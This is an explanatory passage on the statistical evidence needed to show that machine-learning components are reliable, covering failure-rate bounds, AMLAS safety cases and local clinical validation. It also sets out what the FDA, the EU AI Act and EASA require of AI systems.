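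A narrow task best supports an assurance claim when the system's surroundings are also simple. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, give the examples of a self-moving crane in a factory and a heavy truck in an open mine. Such machines may still have extreme safety requirements, but their surroundings are simpler, and developers are under less pressure to keep changing the machines. There are then fewer types of input to test, and tests stay relevant for longer.

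### When the profile is wrong

The limit in the example depends heavily on the 2% share of untested inputs. If those inputs make up 5% of use instead, the limit rises from about 3% to about 6%. The developers should therefore allow for uncertainty in the profile as well as in the tests. If they estimated the 2% from 20 examples among 1,000 random field inputs, the true share could plausibly be 2.9%, which would raise the limit to 3.9%.

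The developers may also have left a type of input off the list. The 3/n rule applies here too. If people look through 1,000 random field inputs and find none outside the listed types, such inputs make up at most about 0.3% of use. This check needs no correct labels, but people have to recognise an unfamiliar type, and they may not notice a change such as a new scanner setting.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, address tests whose mix of conditions differs from the mix in use. Suppose an automatic braking system passes 1,000 tests, 950 by day and 50 at night. If the system is used in those proportions, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%. If half its use is at night, the worst case consistent with the tests is that every failure happens at night. The night failure rate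 could then be about 6%, and the overall rate about 3%, ten times the limit for the original mix.

Developers can update the profile as they learn more about how people use the system. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) estimates the failure rate on a type of input as 1/(t + 2) after t failure-free tests. For the braking system, the estimated overall rate rises from 0.2% to 1.0% when night use reaches half of all use. The developers would need about 300 more failure-free tests at night to bring it back to 0.2%. If any of those tests failed, the developers would have found a problem that the original mix of tests was likely to miss.

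### Building a safety case

A failure rate is evidence of safety only when someone has worked out which failures matter and how many are acceptable. That reasoning belongs in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), developed at the University of York, provides a widely cited template. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Following them produces 34 separate pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking.

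The argument starts from a requirement on the whole system and derives requirements on the model that can be tested. In one of the AMLAS examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing. The developers turn this into requirements on the model's output, such as locating a person to within five pixels and detecting whether anyone is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. They also set robustness requirements, under which the model has to work in the full range of lighting the car will meet and whatever the person's pose.

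Each requirement then determines what data the developers must collect. If the car will drive in street lighting, the data must include it. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for predicting kidney failure that doctors would use for both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from men. A requirement that the data be balanced between the sexes would have exposed the problem before training began.

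For verification, AMLAS requires data that the development team has never seen and at least one check for every safety requirement. How independent the data should be depends on what is at stake. For a critical medical model, they might come from different hospitals. After deployment, the system has to keep checking the assumptions behind the argument. If the developers verified a pedestrian detector only in daylight, the car should measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark. When correct answers arrive late, label-free monitoring such as Pouget and colleagues' filter can give an earlier warning if its assumptions hold.

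AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as given. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, add a way to derive numerical risk targets. They list the hazards, trace which combinations of component failures would cause each one, and divide the system's target among the components. They suggest setting the system's target so that it is at least as safe as a human or a system without AI.

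Suppose a vehicle is allowed to miss at most one pedestrian in a million, and its radar misses one in 100. If the camera and the radar fail independently, the camera can miss up to one in 10,000, a rate that a large test can verify. But if all the camera's misses happen in heavy rain, when the radar misses half of all pedestrians, the vehicle misses 50 in a million. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about backup software, where programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others.

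The problem also affects AMLAS's suggested remedy for a detector with 80% accuracy, which is to take the majority answer from a series of frames. With five independent frames, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But if poor light makes a pedestrian hard to see in one frame, the next four will probably be no better. The developers can't calculate the system's accuracy from single-frame accuracy, so they need to test whole sequences.

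### Stress tests as checks of stated behaviour

Some requirements describe a behaviour, such as recognising people in any pose, instead of an average, and developers need a stress test to check them. If a requirement allows no exceptions, one clear failure shows that the model doesn't meet it, however high its overall accuracy. The developers can then improve the model or replace the requirement with one that states how often the model may fail.

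A passed stress test is weaker evidence. If a model recognises the person in all 600 randomly selected pictures with unusual poses, its failure rate on such pictures is at most 0.5%. To learn what this implies for the overall failure rate, the developers still have to multiply that bound by how often such poses occur. The result also applies only to the copy they tested.

Some behaviours can be proved mathematically, but they may not be the ones users care about. Hawkins and colleagues point out that knowing that a network's answer on one image will stay the same under a pixel change of less than 0.06 reveals little about how the network will cope with rain. Zhao and colleagues add that a classifier that always answers "dog" is perfectly robust to small changes but useless, so a robustness result supports a reliability claim only if the stable answer is also correct.

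### Validating a clinical model in general or at each hospital

In medicine, the profile changes from one hospital to the next. The traditional view is that a model has to perform well at outside hospitals before anyone relies on it. But Futoma, Simons and colleagues argue in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care* (2020) that a broad demand for generalisability can rule out models that would be useful where they were built. A model that relies on one hospital's practices may help that hospital's patients even if it fails elsewhere.

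AMLAS cites their article for the example of models that predict which COVID-19 patients will die in intensive care. These models are highly sensitive to each hospital's criteria for admitting patients to intensive care, which depend on how many beds are free. If a surge of patients fills the beds, a model can become less accurate in its own hospital within weeks.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that no prediction model is validated permanently. Patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time, so a model's performance is likely to vary too. They call for more external validation studies, designed to measure how much performance varies, along with monitoring and updating.

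In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose that each hospital test a model on its own data before using it, and repeat the test for as long as the model is in use. The four health systems that tested Epic's sepsis model had different alarm thresholds, which supports this proposal.

One objection to relying on local tests is that many hospitals have too few cases. Suppose sepsis affects 1.8% of patients, as at MetroHealth, and the alarm catches 60% of those cases. A local test on 1,000 patients would include only 18 with sepsis, and the margin of error on the 60% would be about 23 percentage points. With 10,000 patients, it would still be about 7 points. Frequent retesting also makes a hospital more likely to flag a sound model by mistake. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of doing so,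 the chance of at least one mistaken flag in a year is 46%.

A second reply is that a local test can't reveal a shortcut that works locally. The X-ray model that recognised which department an image came from would pass tests at its own hospital until a department bought a new machine. Recurring tests would detect the drop in accuracy only after it happened. A test at other hospitals could have revealed the weakness beforehand.

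The number of external hospitals also matters. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for past projects applies to hospitals too, if they are random draws from one population. A model that has met its target at all five hospitals where it was tested has an 86% chance of meeting it at the next. For a 95% chance, it must have met the target at 18 out of 18. Version 2 of the sepsis model had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at its four sites. If we also assume that such scores are normally distributed, a fifth site's AUROC could plausibly be as low as 0.71.

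A hospital can use external tests to judge whether a model is worth trying and how widely its performance might vary. These tests rarely justify a precise figure for a hospital that took no part in them, so a claim about performance there has to rest mainly on local cases. A small hospital may have to pool its results with those of similar hospitals and accept a less precise claim.

### A weak claim rewritten

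The camera model's developers could advertise it as "over 95% accurate", since it scored 96.6% on their test set. The claim leaves out where and when this is true, and it is false in the vans. Now suppose the delivery firm checks 250 random daylight images from its own vans, each from a different trip, and finds five errors. It could then make this claim:

> Version 1 of the model, with the cameras now in this firm's vans, mislabels at most 5% of daylight images without snow (95% confidence; five errors in 250 randomly chosen images, each from a separate trip). The vans do not use the model's output when a sensor detects low light or the driver reports snow. The claim lapses after six months, or sooner if the model is retrained or the cameras change.

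Five errors in 250 images put the upper limit on the error rate at about 4.2%, so the evidence supports the claim of 5%. A representative sample of night images would not support the same figure, because the model is wrong on 30% of them. The firm made the claim defensible by excluding night driving, which is half of its driving, and it needs another way to handle those journeys.

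## What regulators ask for

Regulators decide what evidence developers must produce for products that can injure people. This evidence can come from tests before release, from the sites where customers use the system, or from monitoring after sale. As of late 2026, many of the rules on such evidence for AI are still drafts or do not yet apply.

### The FDA and medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the United States. Most AI devices reach the market by the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. As evidence, the company often submits a test on stored cases.

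In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Wu and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries of 130 AI devices cleared between 2015 and 2020. For 126 devices, the summaries described only retrospective studies, and none described a prospective study of any of the 54 high-risk devices. Only 37 summaries reported a test at more than one site. Companies may have done tests that the summaries leave out, but hospitals can't use those results to choose a device unless they can see them.

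A later count is more favourable. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, examined 521 authorisations and found prospective validation for 148, but no published clinical validation for 226, or 43%.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) describes retrospective tests as useful for a baseline but "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

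The FDA's broadest advice on AI devices is a 67-page draft from January 2025. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, describes it as covering the whole life of a product. The draft recommends testing on data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients, and reporting results for subgroups. It also describes what a company should submit if it plans to monitor performance after sale. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, the guidance the agency will publish if resources permit.

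Even with representative test data, an average can hide a failure at one hospital. Suppose a company tests a device on equal numbers of ill patients from ten hospitals, and the device's sensitivity is 92% at nine of them and 60% at the tenth. The average is 88.8%, which would meet a target of 85%, so the problem would be visible only in separate results for each hospital.

### Approving changes in advance

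A company that retrains a cleared model may need a new application. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain changes in advance, and the company can then make them without applying each time (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and validating them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The current guidance on these plans dates from August 2025.

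For example, the supplier of an X-ray model might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The plan could require at least 90% sensitivity on images from that scanner, with no loss on images from the old ones. Each new version has to pass before release, because a test result applies only to the version tested. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) also allows for changes at individual sites, so a plan can include evidence from the place of use.

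One weakness of the plan is that a supplier can keep retraining the model until a version passes. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the attempts are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten will pass. The plan therefore needs to limit attempts or require fresh test cases. A larger weakness is that the plan covers only changes to the model. If a hospital starts treating different patients while the model stays the same, the plan doesn't require a new test unless the supplier has also committed to monitoring.

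Companies must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, but these reports are a poor way to detect a drop in average accuracy. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at a hospital with 100 cancers a year, doctors relying on the model would miss ten more a year. Each would look like an ordinary missed diagnosis unless someone compared the totals.

In its request for comment, the FDA asked companies and hospitals how they measure performance in deployment, where they get their data, and what decline prompts them to act. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025. The request set no policy, and the agency said its purpose was to gather information on methods already in use.

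### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its main demands on high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, most medical devices that use AI are high-risk, except for a narrow group that manufacturers may certify themselves.

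Article 10 deals with dataset shift most directly. It requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. As far as that purpose requires, the data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used. A blood test for older men could hardly meet this standard if its healthy samples came from university students. But the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) defines the purpose. If the provider says the system is for adults in European hospitals, the article does not clearly require data from each hospital that buys it.

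Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it sets no minimum score. Providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires them to disclose known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. A provider would have to warn buyers about a failure it knew of, such as a camera model that fails at night, but would have nothing to report if it hadn't noticed that its X-ray model relies on metal markers.

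Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Providers must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, including data from the organisations that use it. This could reveal a decline that a pre-release test missed, if someone obtains the correct answers for real cases to check the system against. It would work less well where those answers arrive late, or where people change the outcome by acting on the system's output, as doctors do when they respond to a sepsis alarm.

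The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 10 and 15 apply to the listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 10 and 15 apply to high-risk AI in regulated products |
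| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Article 72 is in a different chapter, whose general starting date was 2 August 2026. But it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems have been postponed, so it has little practical effect yet.

Older systems are largely exempt. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements unless it significantly changes the design. This exemption suits dataset shift poorly because shift can make a model fail without any change to its design. A scan reader first sold in July 2028 could be introduced at hospitals with very different patients in 2030 and remain exempt, although medical device law would still apply.

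The 2026 amendments also make it easier to gather field evidence before a sale. Developers of AI for medical devices and some other regulated products will be able to test it in real conditions, on their own or with prospective users, subject to safeguards. The amendments do not make these tests a general condition of sale.

### Machine learning in aviation

In a September paper for aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. EASA suggests that regulators ask, among other things, whether tests cover normal, abnormal and rare conditions, and how the applicant will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment.

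EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026 the agency released a new version of its technical guidance for comment. The new version also covers advanced automation and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

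These documents combine testing before release with monitoring, and the testing requirements are hard to meet. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, say that current EASA guidelines call for complete coverage of the operational design domain, with proof that no critical gaps remain. Conditions such as visibility and altitude can combine in millions of ways, and if a system passed one test in each combination, its failure rate in any one of them could still plausibly be as high as 95%. Developers therefore need some reason to think that the system behaves similarly in neighbouring combinations.

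Covering every listed condition also can't reveal a failure caused by a condition the developers left out. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for giving limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about operations into evidence about a model. EASA has managed a research project on part of this problem, MLEAP, which examined whether data are representative and whether models generalise and are robust.

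The proposed specifications do not yet cover systems whose failure could be catastrophic or systems that keep learning in operation, according to 120mAGL's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a website about drone rules. The first exclusion is consistent with the limits of testing, since no practical number of trials could show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours.

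For lower risks, EASA would match the evidence to how much people rely on the system. A tool may need no separate approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Having a person present is not enough, because people can trust a system too much. For instance, an engineer who looks only at the parts a model flags as damaged would not find damage in the parts it fails to flag.

### Cost, delay and small hospitals

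Companies object most strongly to proving the same thing twice. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, estimates in *AI omnibus* (2026) that freeing machinery makers from a second assessment saves a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in its first year. Medical device makers did not get the same relief, and MedTech Europe argues in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that they should meet the AI requirements through existing device law alone.

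Both groups represent companies that would benefit from lighter rules. The €600,000 is an upper figure for duplicated work and is little help in estimating the cost or value of testing a model in the field. The objection has some official support, since the EU acknowledges in its amendments that the burden is heavier than expected and allows the Commission to remove requirements that existing product law already covers.

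Delaying a system that works can also harm patients. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If the same difference held elsewhere, a programme screening 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer cancers for each year it waited, though some of those cancers would never have caused harm.

Local validation is hardest for small hospitals, which may need years to collect enough positive cases. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that only 61% of hospitals using predictive models in a 2023 survey had evaluated the models' accuracy on local data.

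Requiring every hospital to validate every model alone could therefore leave small hospitals without useful systems, or with tests too small to detect a failure. Making suppliers pool results from similar hospitals would be cheaper, and Article 72 already requires suppliers to collect performance data. Cost is a much weaker objection to publishing results that already exist. A supplier that has tested its model at five hospitals could report each hospital's score and number of patients for little more than the cost of reporting the average.
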